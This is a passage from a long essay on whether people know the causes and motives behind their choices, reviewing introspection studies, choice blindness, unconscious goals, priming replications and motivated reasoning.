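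In another study, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and later took part in a word-association task. The researchers expected the pair "ocean-moon" to make students who had learned it more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, eight such word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained their answers immediately afterwards. Nearly all of them could recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason. Instead they said, for instance, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

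When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. To see whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who claimed an influence with the number who had probably been influenced. Suppose 20 out of 100 students say "Tide" after learning the cue, and only 10 out of 100 say it without the cue. The cue has then probably changed about ten answers, so if 15 students say it influenced them, about five must be wrong. In the actual study, the number claiming an influence ranged from 0 to 244 per cent of the number influenced, depending on the word.

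A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier shows more directly how people choose among possible causes. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together, although the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Many then said the idea had just dawned on them. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

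Maier had also found that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, did not help anyone. When he showed some people this hint before the useful one, all of them said that the useless hint had helped and denied that the useful one had played any part. We would expect this mistake if people were judging by resemblance, because a weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a moving cord alone.

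### Why the observers matter

These mistakes show that people missed a cause, but not that they were relying on causal theories, since they might have been introspecting badly. Correct answers do not distinguish introspection from theory either, because a good theory would also produce them. Nisbett and Wilson needed a comparison with people who held the same theories but could not have introspected the process.

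Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made this comparison using a fictitious application for a counselling job. Women read a long file about the applicant. The researchers varied whether it mentioned that she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then said how each of these five factors had affected each rating. The researchers worked out the actual average effect of each factor by comparing the ratings that different groups gave.

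A separate group of observers never saw the file. They only answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect their liking for her. The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they show no such pattern.

| Rating | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with the real effects |
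|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence. But the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98, presumably because everyone knows that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. The readers' accuracy is therefore no evidence that they had introspected.

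The argument depends mostly on the other ratings. The readers were badly wrong about what had affected their liking for the applicant, and their reports closely matched the guesses of people who had read nothing. If the readers had been looking inward and making mistakes, there would be no particular reason for their mistakes to match outsiders' guesses. The simpler explanation is that both groups relied on the same ideas about what makes someone likeable. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description.

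They reported a similar result for the word pairs. Observers tended to pick out the same cues as the students, and neither group's judgements matched the cues' real effects. They reported no such comparison for the stockings, so their most famous study supports their theory less than the less familiar ones do.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to show that a particular person's explanation was false, which comparing averages cannot do. An experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On some trials, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind each photograph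 to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter made the switch on three of them. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some five, and some as long as they liked. Out of 354 switches, participants noticed 46 at the time, or 13 per cent. Counting those who said in a later interview that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Participants noticed more switches when they had unlimited time, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers call this failure to notice the switch *choice blindness*.

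Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. Stronger evidence comes from Vogel (2024), who found in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* that people still missed some switches when the instructions told them to look out for false feedback.

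Participants who missed the switch explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so these cannot have been the reasons for the original choice. Others, still drawing on their original choice, gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said that he had picked her because she smiled.

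Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and confidence without knowing which ones followed a switch, and found no difference between explanations of true choices and those of false ones. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports on explanations from another 80 people, who missed nearly three quarters of the switches. The researchers counted the kinds of words in these explanations and compared their meanings statistically, but again found very few differences.

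The experiment shows that neither the speaker nor the listener can rely on how natural an explanation sounds to judge whether it is true. It does not require the conclusion that people also make up their reasons for ordinary choices, a possibility that Johansson and colleagues raise but describe as a radical reading. False memories can be as detailed and confident as true ones, but this does not mean that all memories are false. The switch also gave people wrong information about what they had chosen, which seldom happens in ordinary life.

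A case from neurology leaves less doubt about whether the speaker could have known the real cause. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech, but in these patients it does not receive what the right half sees. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw that only his left half could see and a snowy scene that only his right half could see. They asked him to point to related pictures, and he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left, which the right half controls. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

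His left hemisphere had information about the shovel he had pointed to but not about the snow, so it could not have reported the reason for that choice, yet he did not say that he had no idea. According to NEJM Clinician, Gazzaniga has proposed that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex produces explanations for things, even when the explanations are wrong. If Gazzaniga is right, people with intact brains do something similar, but a split-brain patient cannot show how often, because the surgery removed a route by which the rest of us can report what we have seen.

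### What the early studies did not establish

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller soon challenged Nisbett and Wilson's argument. In 1978 they replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also thought that several of the studies had used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the study by Nisbett and Bellows, they found what they considered clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They suggested that researchers ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

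Averages can conceal self-knowledge. Suppose the spilt coffee makes half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like the applicant less, by the same amount, and each reader correctly reports her own reaction. The average effect and the average reported effect will both be zero. An observer who guesses that the coffee makes no difference will then seem as well informed as the readers, although she knows nothing about any of them.

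The correlations in the table are also uncertain, because each is based on only five details. With so few points, two unrelated sets of numbers will have a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The close match between readers and observers across all four ratings is still impressive, but the low figures in the last column are weak evidence that the readers had no insight.

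In the 1980s, Peter White raised the more general problem that Nisbett and Wilson's proposal was untestable as it stood, because nobody could establish how much introspection contributes to a given report. People with some introspective access might still give inaccurate reports, and people with none might guess correctly. Johansson and colleagues say research along these lines then stalled, which is partly why they turned to switching photographs.

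Nisbett and Wilson claimed less than many readers suppose. They wrote that their studies could not show that people are never accurate about their mental processes. Someone who paid close attention while making a judgement, or who had practised doing so, might be more accurate than people who answer questions afterwards. They also granted that people know their own sensations, plans and evaluations better than observers do, but they doubted whether people can observe how these come about.

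*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that the stocking study does not test introspection. It distinguishes the process of deciding from its psychological causes, and argues that only the process is a proper target of introspection. It also argues that sceptics have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a decision.

The objection seems right about introspection. A shopper who notices herself comparing the stockings and settling on the last pair may be introspecting perfectly well, even if she has no idea that its position affected her. Nobody should expect her to detect a position effect by looking inward, since the researchers discovered it by counting many people's choices. But she was asked why she chose that pair, and her answer was incomplete because it left out the effect of its position.

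### When people do know how they chose

Until recently there was little good evidence about how well people understand their more deliberate choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested this in five studies, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it later.

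The standard way to describe such a choice is to give each attribute a weight *w* for how much it matters to the person and a score *x* for how well the option does on it. The value of an option is then

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Suppose someone choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen a weight of 0.20 and everything else zero. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 for size and 0.1 for the kitchen, is worth 0.695 to her. A small home with a good kitchen, scoring 0.3 and 0.9, is worth 0.405, so she should choose the large one.

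A full calculation of which option to choose takes into account how much the options differ on each attribute and how important that attribute is. People often simplify this. They may go by a single attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or consider only which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted models of all these methods to each person's choices and found that only 40 per cent of participants used the full calculation. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they probably misjudged how much people knew about their own choices.

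The researchers then compared each person's reported weights with the weights that best fitted her choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Some people had relied on only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly. Participants were less good at identifying their method of choosing. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it completely right, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

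The other two studies gave observers much more information than Nisbett and Bellows had given theirs. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, and could earn a bonus for working out the weights and method behind them. The participants had no bonus but still did better than the observers. Their average correlations for the weights were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, this is evidence of awareness.

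The result surprised specialists as well. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more.

The participants might have been more accurate than the observers without introspecting, by remembering past decisions or relying on theories about themselves. People with more experience of choosing homes or films should then have reported more accurately how much weight they gave each feature, but they did not. Observers also did no better when their background was similar to the participant's. These results make the alternatives less likely, though Morris and colleagues accept that they do not rule them out.

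These results are compatible with the position effect. The participants reported on attributes that were in front of them and that they had reason to weigh, whereas the shoppers had no reason to weigh position. Someone can know that she cares more about size than about kitchens and still not notice that she favours whichever home she sees last. The new studies therefore count against the general claim that people do not know why they choose, but not against the narrower claim that they miss causes they would never have considered as reasons.

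The implications of these studies for the candidate are less clear, because the participants had no motive to misjudge how much they valued a large kitchen. Morris and colleagues suggest that in social choices people may be motivated to remain ignorant of their biases, or unwilling to admit them. The candidate may know quite accurately how much weight she gave the small sample without knowing that she would have given it less weight in a friend's paper.

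### The same mistake from either kind of cause

Imagine that a second shopper also picks the stockings on the right, but because she hopes to please the assistant standing next to them. She doesn't realise this, and sincerely says that the stockings are more finely knitted. The first shopper, who was influenced only by the order in which she looked, says the same. If an interviewer suggests the real cause to each of them, both will probably deny it.

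Comparing them with observers would not help either. An outsider guessing why people choose stockings will mention the knit, as both women did. The comparison can show whether a speaker knew more than an outsider, but not what cause they both missed.

One of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments leaves open whether an unconscious mechanism or a hidden motive shaped people's judgements. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being cold and rigid. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and said that it had made them like him less. But most of those who saw the warm version found the accent attractive, so dislike of the teacher had made the accent seem irritating, not the other way round. The dislike may simply have spread from one judgement to the next, whether or not this served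 any aim, or the students who saw the cold version may have wanted further grounds for disliking him. Either way, they would have made the same mistake about the cause.

A motive can affect how people explain their behaviour without having affected the behaviour itself. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, and that they persistently deny that the presence of others influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people may be highly motivated to deny that something so trivial could affect whether they help. If so, a wish to think well of themselves might explain the denial, even if no wish explains the failure to help.

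The candidate's reasons are no more revealing. Anyone criticising a paper would mention a small sample and a loose step in the argument, and she would have mentioned them even if the real cause had been a bad night's sleep. If her explanation is wrong, she missed a cause, but we can't tell from that whether the cause was a mechanism or a motive.

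## What makes a hidden cause a motive

Tiredness and a wish for the post could lead the candidate to the same verdict and explanation, but they would lead to different behaviour if the circumstances changed. Suppose a friend points out that the sample was not small. If she was harsh only because she was tired, she will probably think a little better of the paper. If she wants it to be weak, she is likely to find another fault. If the university cancels the post, she no longer has anything to gain from harshness, but she will be as tired as before.

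Someone with a goal can pursue it by different means. She keeps trying when one fails, and she stops when she has reached the goal or no longer values it. A mere process may produce something useful, but it does not adjust in these ways. The man at the stereoscope would see depth even if someone paid him not to. In *The motivational unconscious*, Kihlstrom (2019) reports that Melissa Ferguson and her colleagues attribute persistence and flexibility to unconscious goals as well as conscious ones. If they are right, we can look for persistence and flexibility without asking the person anything.

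These marks can mislead. The candidate may still think the paper weak after the post is no longer available, simply because she has convinced herself, so her judgment of her rival's next paper would be more revealing. She may also have a habit of disparaging this colleague that began with a goal and has outlasted it.

### From habit back to goal

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes how psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions in rats. The rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. In a separate stage, some rats get the pellets together with an injection that makes them sick, so they come to refuse the pellets. The others get the pellets and the injection on different days and still like the pellets. All the rats can then press the lever again, but it delivers no pellets, so they can't learn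 anything new about what it produces. If the rats that now refuse the pellets press less than the others, they were pressing to get food. If both groups press equally often, the pressing is a habit, which the surroundings trigger whether or not the rat wants the pellets.

In one experiment, Bouton and his colleagues trained rats for long enough that putting them off the pellets made no difference to how much they pressed the lever. They treated other rats the same way, but unexpectedly fed them a different kind of pellet for half an hour just before the final test. Among these rats, those that had been put off the original pellets pressed less than those that hadn't. A fuller stomach cannot explain the difference, because both groups had eaten the same meal. The lever and the training were also the same, yet the habit had become an action aimed at food again.

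Bouton suggests that a surprise may make an animal attend to what it is doing. He recalls driving to his laboratory and then realising that it was Sunday and he had meant to go to the grocery store. He had begun the familiar drive without regard to his goal, but could change direction once he noticed his mistake.

The amount of practice does not reliably predict whether an action has become a habit. Rats can form a habit after about 360 rewards in long, continuous sessions. But rats were still pressing a lever for the sake of the food after more than 1,000 rewards when food was available only during short tones and came in only half of them. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which repetition failed to create habits in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, add that experimenters may mistake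 a goal-directed action for a habit if they have not made the reward unattractive enough, because the person may still want it.

### Unconscious motives without repression

A rat can press a lever in pursuit of a goal, but the test doesn't show whether the rat is aware of that goal. Billon (2011), in *Have we vindicated the motivational unconscious yet?*, sets three conditions for what he calls the motivational unconscious. The person must be unconscious of a mental state, the state must be able to motivate her actions, and it must typically be unconscious because of repression.

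Billon uses "motive" to mean something that makes sense of an action and helps us predict it. A judge who asks a defendant why he did it wants to know his motive, whereas a neurophysiologist asking the same question may be looking only for a cause. The position of the stockings helped cause the shoppers' choices, but it does not make sense of them as a motive would.

Repression, for Billon, is something a person does intentionally, though not necessarily after any deliberation. He compares it to bombing a bridge. The pilot means to destroy the bridge, but he may also kill civilians without meaning to. A person who represses a fear means to keep it from herself, as the pilot means to hit the bridge, and does not lose sight of it as a side effect of doing something else. One of his examples is a woman who insists that her cancer diagnosis is wrong and yet avoids her doctors and any conversation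 about medicine. (Whether anyone can intentionally deceive herself without paradox is a question for a later section.)

A hidden motive does not require repression. Suppose a man often carries his neighbour's shopping because he wants her to admire him. He has never thought about why he does it, and when asked, he sincerely says that he likes to be useful. He is unaware of the wish that guides his behaviour, but he need not have done anything to keep it out of his awareness. He may just have accepted the first respectable explanation that occurred to him. Billon's word "typically" allows for such cases, and he notes that Freud may have thought some unconscious states could never become conscious, in which case repression could not explain why they are unconscious.

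An investigator might show that the man has this motive by finding that he stops helping when his neighbour will never know who carried the bags. The investigator would need further evidence to show that he was hiding the motive from himself.

### Unnoticed cues and unnoticed motives

Kihlstrom distinguishes three ways in which motivation can be unconscious. Something a person plainly sees may arouse a motive automatically. She may not notice what arouses the motive. Or she may be unaware of the motive itself.

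A motive is hidden in the full sense only if the person who has it is unaware of it. A woman who walks past a bakery and suddenly wants bread may not realise that the smell caused the desire, but she knows that she wants bread. The candidate's case is less straightforward because she would readily admit to wanting the post. But her reading is guided by a desire for the paper to be weak, which she would deny having.

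The best-known evidence for automatic motives comes from John Bargh and his colleagues. In 2001 they reported an experiment in which 78 people solved word-search puzzles. Some of the puzzles contained words such as "win" and "succeed", and others contained neutral words such as "carpet". People who had searched for the achievement words found more words in later puzzles. In another experiment, the effect was stronger after a five-minute delay. If the words had merely brought related ideas to mind, we would expect their influence to fade, whereas someone with an unfulfilled goal may well remain eager to pursue it.

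Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated the experiment and had participants draw folded, taped puzzles from a box so that the experimenter could not know which words they received. Among the 98 people in the analysis, those who had seen achievement words found an average of 17.8 words out of 30, and the others found 19.4. A second experiment, with 66 people and a five-minute delay, also showed no benefit. Shanks, Newell and colleagues (2013), in *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, tried to improve people's general-knowledge answers by bringing to mind ideas such as "professor". They found no effect in nine experiments with 475 people. Offering money did improve performance, so people could do better when they had a reason to.

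Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, combined 133 studies and found a small average effect of such words on behaviour. According to *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation*, it was *d* = 0.33, where

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread. In the first experiment by Harris and colleagues it was about 3.8 words, so an effect of 0.33 would be about one and a quarter extra words. A study of 78 people in two equal groups would detect an effect that small only about three times in ten. If researchers publish mainly their successes, the published average will therefore be too high. The failure by Harris and colleagues is hard to attribute to chance alone, because their 95 per cent confidence interval for *d*, −0.64 to 0.15, excludes 0.33.

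Later reviews have not ended the dispute. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, analysed 351 studies and concluded that the effect is robust, but a blog post, Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), argues that their evidence does not support this. Researchers also disagree about studies of priming in workplaces. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* raises doubts about this research, while Latham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, defend an earlier analysis that found a moderate effect.

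Even a reliable average would not show that the words gave people goals. Dai and colleagues include studies that prompt action with the word "go", but someone can move faster after reading "go" without acquiring a goal. Kihlstrom also objects that researchers often call an effect automatic just because they did not tell people to produce it. A simple puzzle leaves people plenty of attention for other thoughts, and three participants in the first experiment by Harris and colleagues worked out what the experiment was about.

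### Coins that nobody sees

Experimenters can rule out such guesses by showing a cue very briefly, with a pattern before or after it, so that people do not consciously see it. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues did this with pictures of a penny and a pound coin. Participants then squeezed a handle, and the harder they squeezed, the more of the coin's value they won. They squeezed harder for the pound, and a part of the brain involved in reward was more active.

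This is good evidence that an unseen cue can affect how hard people try. But the participants knew they were squeezing for money and presumably wanted it. Billon therefore counts the unseen coin as a cause that influenced their motivation, not as an unconscious motive. Henk Aarts and Ruud Custers have also paired goals with pleasant cues that people did not notice. According to *The Addict in Us all*, the participants then reported wanting to pursue those goals more, so they were aware of the desire, though not of what had strengthened it.

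Unseen cues also have limited effects. Kihlstrom reports that the influence of an unseen word usually fades in less than a second, too soon for most studies of motivation. Anthony Greenwald found that an unseen word such as "enemy" could affect how quickly people judged other words as positive or negative, but he could not get the effect with "enemy loses", which requires people to combine two negative words into a positive meaning. This makes it hard to believe earlier claims that psychoanalytic messages such as "Mommy and I are one", shown for four thousandths of a second, could arouse deep wishes.

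### Motives in stories

McClelland's research on the motives in people's stories about ambiguous pictures is more relevant to hidden motives, because it concerns desires that people may not know they have. A boy in a picture with a violin, for instance, might be about to go on stage or might be wishing he were outside playing baseball.

These scores barely correlate with how people describe their own motives in questionnaires. Kihlstrom cites a review of 36 studies of the achievement motive in which the average correlation was zero. A 2014 meta-analysis found correlations of 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power.

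The stories do predict some behaviour, though weakly, which is some evidence that they aren't just a poor measure of motivation. People whose stories contain more about achievement tend to do better at tasks that leave them some freedom in how to respond, whereas questionnaires better predict performance on tasks that constrain responses.

People may still know about the motives in their stories and choose not to disclose them. Telling a story is also so different from filling in a questionnaire that the scores might disagree even if both measured the same conscious desire. In one study, story scores for *different* motives agreed with each other better than story and questionnaire scores for the *same* motive did. When researchers rewrote a questionnaire to match what coders look for in stories about achievement, its correlation with the stories was still only 0.17. This suggests that different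 definitions of achievement are not the only reason the two methods disagree, but the difference in format could still contribute.

Kihlstrom contrasts this with research on implicit memory, where experimenters can give everyone the same word fragment. They ask some people to complete it with a word they remember studying and others to complete it with whatever word comes to mind, so the two tasks differ only in whether they require conscious recollection.

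In 2009 Oliver Schultheiss and colleagues tried something similar with motives. They asked people to imagine being a character in the picture and then answer questions about it. The answers hardly agreed with either the stories or the usual questionnaires, which also disagreed with each other. Kihlstrom concludes that unconscious motivation is plausible but "not yet proven". That seems fair, although a hidden motive as specific as the candidate's could exist even if these broad traits do not.

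### What a trait is for and what a person wants

The fact that a trait helped our ancestors to reproduce or gain status does not show that people who have it secretly want children or status. Natural selection may explain why people have a desire without explaining what they desire. Sexual desire presumably evolved because it led to reproduction, but reproduction is not the hidden aim of a couple who use contraception, since they want sex and do not currently want a child.

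In the 1970s the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that self-deception evolved because people deceive others more successfully when they believe what they are saying. Suppose he was right, and a man overrates his own abilities because this helped his ancestors win allies. That doesn't mean the man wants to deceive anyone. If he overrates himself just as much in private, even when the mistake costs him money, he may have a fixed bias that once had a social use. If he does it mainly when he has someone to persuade, a motive is more likely. Trivers's theory is compatible with both explanations, so we cannot use it to decide between them.

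In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue that much of what people do in areas such as charity and medicine serves selfish motives that they avoid noticing. For example, they suggest that people give to charity partly to look generous, and point out that people give more when others are watching. This observation is more useful than a theory about our ancestors because it concerns how giving changes with the chance of being seen.

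A simpler process might produce the same pattern, though. The mere presence of an onlooker might make people more generous, much as the experimental box sets off a rat's habit. We could test this by telling donors that the onlooker cannot see how much they give. They should then give less if they want to look generous, but not if they are only responding to the onlooker's presence.

The argument about medicine is weaker. Simler and Hanson observe that extra medical care often seems to do little for people's health, and they suggest that families seek it partly to show that they care. But a family might also pay for useless treatment because they wrongly believe it works. In that case, their motive is the one they report. To establish a hidden motive, we would need to know what they do when they learn the treatment is useless, or when nobody will find out they paid for it.

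Many people want status, so a hidden desire for it is more plausible than a hidden desire to spread one's genes. We still need evidence that this desire guided the behaviour in question.

### Whether an unconscious motive can be one's own

Some bodily processes show several marks of a goal without being motives. When a woman gets cold, she shivers and the blood vessels in her skin narrow. Both responses help keep her warm and subside when she has warmed up. But her shivering is not caused by a desire to be warm, and she would shiver in an icy lake even if she had gone there to enjoy the cold. By contrast, whether she puts on a coat depends on what she wants and on where she thinks her coat is.

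Some philosophers have doubted that an unconscious state could ever be a person's motive. According to Billon, Ludwig Wittgenstein held that we discover causes by experiment but establish a person's reason partly by getting her to agree with it. On this view, an unconscious state could only be a cause. The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers also thought that unconscious states could cause actions but not make them understandable, though he made an exception for states that a person has merely not noticed. This exception might cover the man who carries his neighbour's shopping.

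Whether someone agrees with an explanation of their behavior is a poor test of what moved them. Many of the people in Johansson's experiment sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, so people can accept a false explanation, and presumably they can also reject a true one. Wittgenstein could reply that he was only describing what we mean by a "reason". We might then have to stop calling the candidate's wish her reason for the verdict, but it could still explain why she reached it.

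José Luis Bermúdez challenges the assumption that only states of the whole person can make sense of an action. When a tennis champion lands the ball just inside the line, part of the explanation lies in motor processes she knows nothing about. Billon agrees, but doubts that such processes could make sense of an action by themselves. They help explain how she placed the ball there, but she was already trying to win the point. He also asks whose intention it would be if it belonged only to some part of her.

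Billon's own answer is that people feel their unconscious motives without being able to identify them. A woman may feel uneasy before a long voyage without being able to say that she is anxious or that the voyage is the cause, but she would notice if the feeling went away. The anxiety is hers because she feels it. This answer works well for fears and cravings, but less well for the candidate, who may want the paper to be weak without feeling anything as she reads it.

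The philosopher Zoe Drayson has argued that whether an unconscious state belongs to the person depends on the criterion we use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with someone who sincerely defends anti-racist beliefs but sorts words or pictures according to racial stereotypes. The bias is not hers if a state must be one she can introspect and endorse, but it may be hers if the state need only be integrated enough to guide her behaviour. It is unclear how much integration is enough, or whether reflexes should count.

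It seems reasonable to count a state as a motive only if it works together with the person's beliefs to determine which means she uses to get what she wants. The candidate's wish meets this condition if she criticizes the sample because she thinks a small one is a weakness, and would look for another fault if she changed her mind about that. Shivering does not depend on her beliefs in this way. Neither does the order of her adjectives, which follows the same rule whatever she wants.

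The unseen coins are a harder case. The participants wanted money, and they squeezed harder for a pound. But in a later experiment, Liane Schmidt and colleagues showed the coin to only one half of the brain at a time, and participants squeezed harder only with the hand controlled by that half. If they had been trying harder because they wanted the pound, we would expect them to squeeze harder with either hand.

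## How a wish changes a conclusion

A man's blood test suggests that he has a serious illness. He feels well and very much wants to be healthy. Over the next few days he reads about the test, remembers that he had a cold when the nurse took his blood, and concludes that the result is probably a mistake. If you asked him why, he could give several reasons, some of them good.

Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning* if what the man wants to be true has changed how he thinks. His wish can lead him to believe he is well only by affecting which questions he asks, what evidence he looks for and how he weighs it.

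### Only as far as the reasons go

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade an impartial observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. They are therefore not free to believe whatever they like, but their wish affects which memories, beliefs and rules of inference they draw on in building the case.

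Ziva Kunda and William Klein tested this with a history quiz. Students saw a man answer a set of questions perfectly. Some expected to be his partner in the quiz, and others his opponent. The opponents rated his ability lower than the partners did, but still above average, since they could hardly ignore a perfect score. They also thought, more than the partners did, that the average student was good at such questions and that luck mattered. Both opinions made his score less impressive. The researchers had assigned students to the two groups at random, so their existing beliefs about quizzes are unlikely to explain the difference.

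Other studies found the same kind of limit. Extraverts who were led to think that introversion helps academic success described themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as much more extraverted than introverts described themselves. Kunda takes such limits as indirect evidence for her account, because if people simply adopted the beliefs they wanted, what they already knew about themselves would not limit how far their beliefs shifted.

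### Where to look and when to stop

The patient first asks himself whether the test could be wrong. It would be better, though less hopeful, to ask how often such results are right. Kunda suggests that a wish may only lead someone to ask whether the conclusion he wants is true. His search for evidence then favors that conclusion because people ordinarily test an idea by looking mainly for facts that fit it.

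Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor found this habit in people who had no obvious stake in the answer. Participants read a detailed account of a woman's behaviour and, some days later, judged whether she would suit a certain job. Whether the job called for an extravert or an introvert, they tended to recall the behaviour that fitted it and to think her suitable.

If Kunda's suggestion is right, motivated reasoning works partly through a mechanism in this report's sense. The patient's wish explains why he asked about errors in the test, but anyone who asked the same question might have found the same reassuring facts. Kunda also considers a larger role for the wish. It might lead the patient to ask whether the laboratory was careless, then whether the test is out of date, then whether his doctor is too cautious, until one of these questions reassures him. We would expect such persistence from someone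 pursuing a goal. In 1990 she thought the evidence could not settle whether wishes do more than raise the first question.

A wish may also affect how long someone keeps looking. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and watched to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's summary that people hoping for green watched the strip much longer before accepting the result. People who got the bad news were also more likely to test themselves again.

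Everyone had watched the same blank paper, so the difference must have come from what the blankness meant to them. It does not follow that a wish was responsible, since most people expect to be healthy and may have found the bad result more surprising. (A later section considers this rival explanation.)

Ditto and Lopez found a similar pattern when people judged a student's intelligence from a series of unflattering cards. People could stop whenever they had made up their minds. According to Gilbert, those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him soon stopped.

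Someone who interprets every observation correctly can still be misled if he stops when he gets the result he wants. Suppose the patient really is ill, and the test detects his illness 80 per cent of the time. If he takes it once, he has a 20 per cent chance of a reassuring result. If he repeats it after each bad result, up to three tests in all, and stops as soon as he gets a good one, his chance of ending with good news is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent (assuming the tests' errors are independent). He can reasonably repeat the test, but he is wrong to give the last result more weight than the bad ones before it, and he would not have asked for another test if the first result had been good.

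### Harder questions for bad news

Thomas Gilovich described how people apply different standards to a claim depending on whether they want it to be true. They ask "Can I believe this?" if they do and "Must I believe this?" if they don't. Almost any claim has something in its favour and something against it, so people can easily find a reason to accept the claims they like and reject the ones they dislike.

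In a study Kunda published in 1987, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men who drank a lot of coffee were not sceptical, though they should have been if heavy coffee drinkers doubted the article because they knew more reasons to think coffee safe. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the risk as minor.

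Kunda and a colleague later asked readers to assess the methods of a study that linked caffeine to the progress of a disease. Readers threatened by the findings listed fewer strengths and rated the methods as less sound. They had read the study carefully and could still tell its stronger features from its weaker ones, but they judged all of it more harshly.

The candidate who faulted her rival's small sample resembles the participants in an experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it does not. Both groups were more critical of the study that contradicted their view. They complained of small samples, poor selection and missing controls. These are all real faults, but the participants' complaints depended on what the study had found.

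Lord and colleagues gave their participants a list of criticisms, so the experiment does not show that people would have thought of these themselves. When participants had so far read only one study and no criticisms, its findings swayed both supporters and opponents. This fits Kunda's view that people accept unwelcome evidence until they have a reason to reject it. A person's existing opinion might also make one result look less plausible, whether or not she wants it to be false.

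### Choosing the standard afterwards

The patient may decide that his family history matters more than his blood test. This might be a reasonable opinion, but he formed it only after learning that his family history was good and his blood test was bad.

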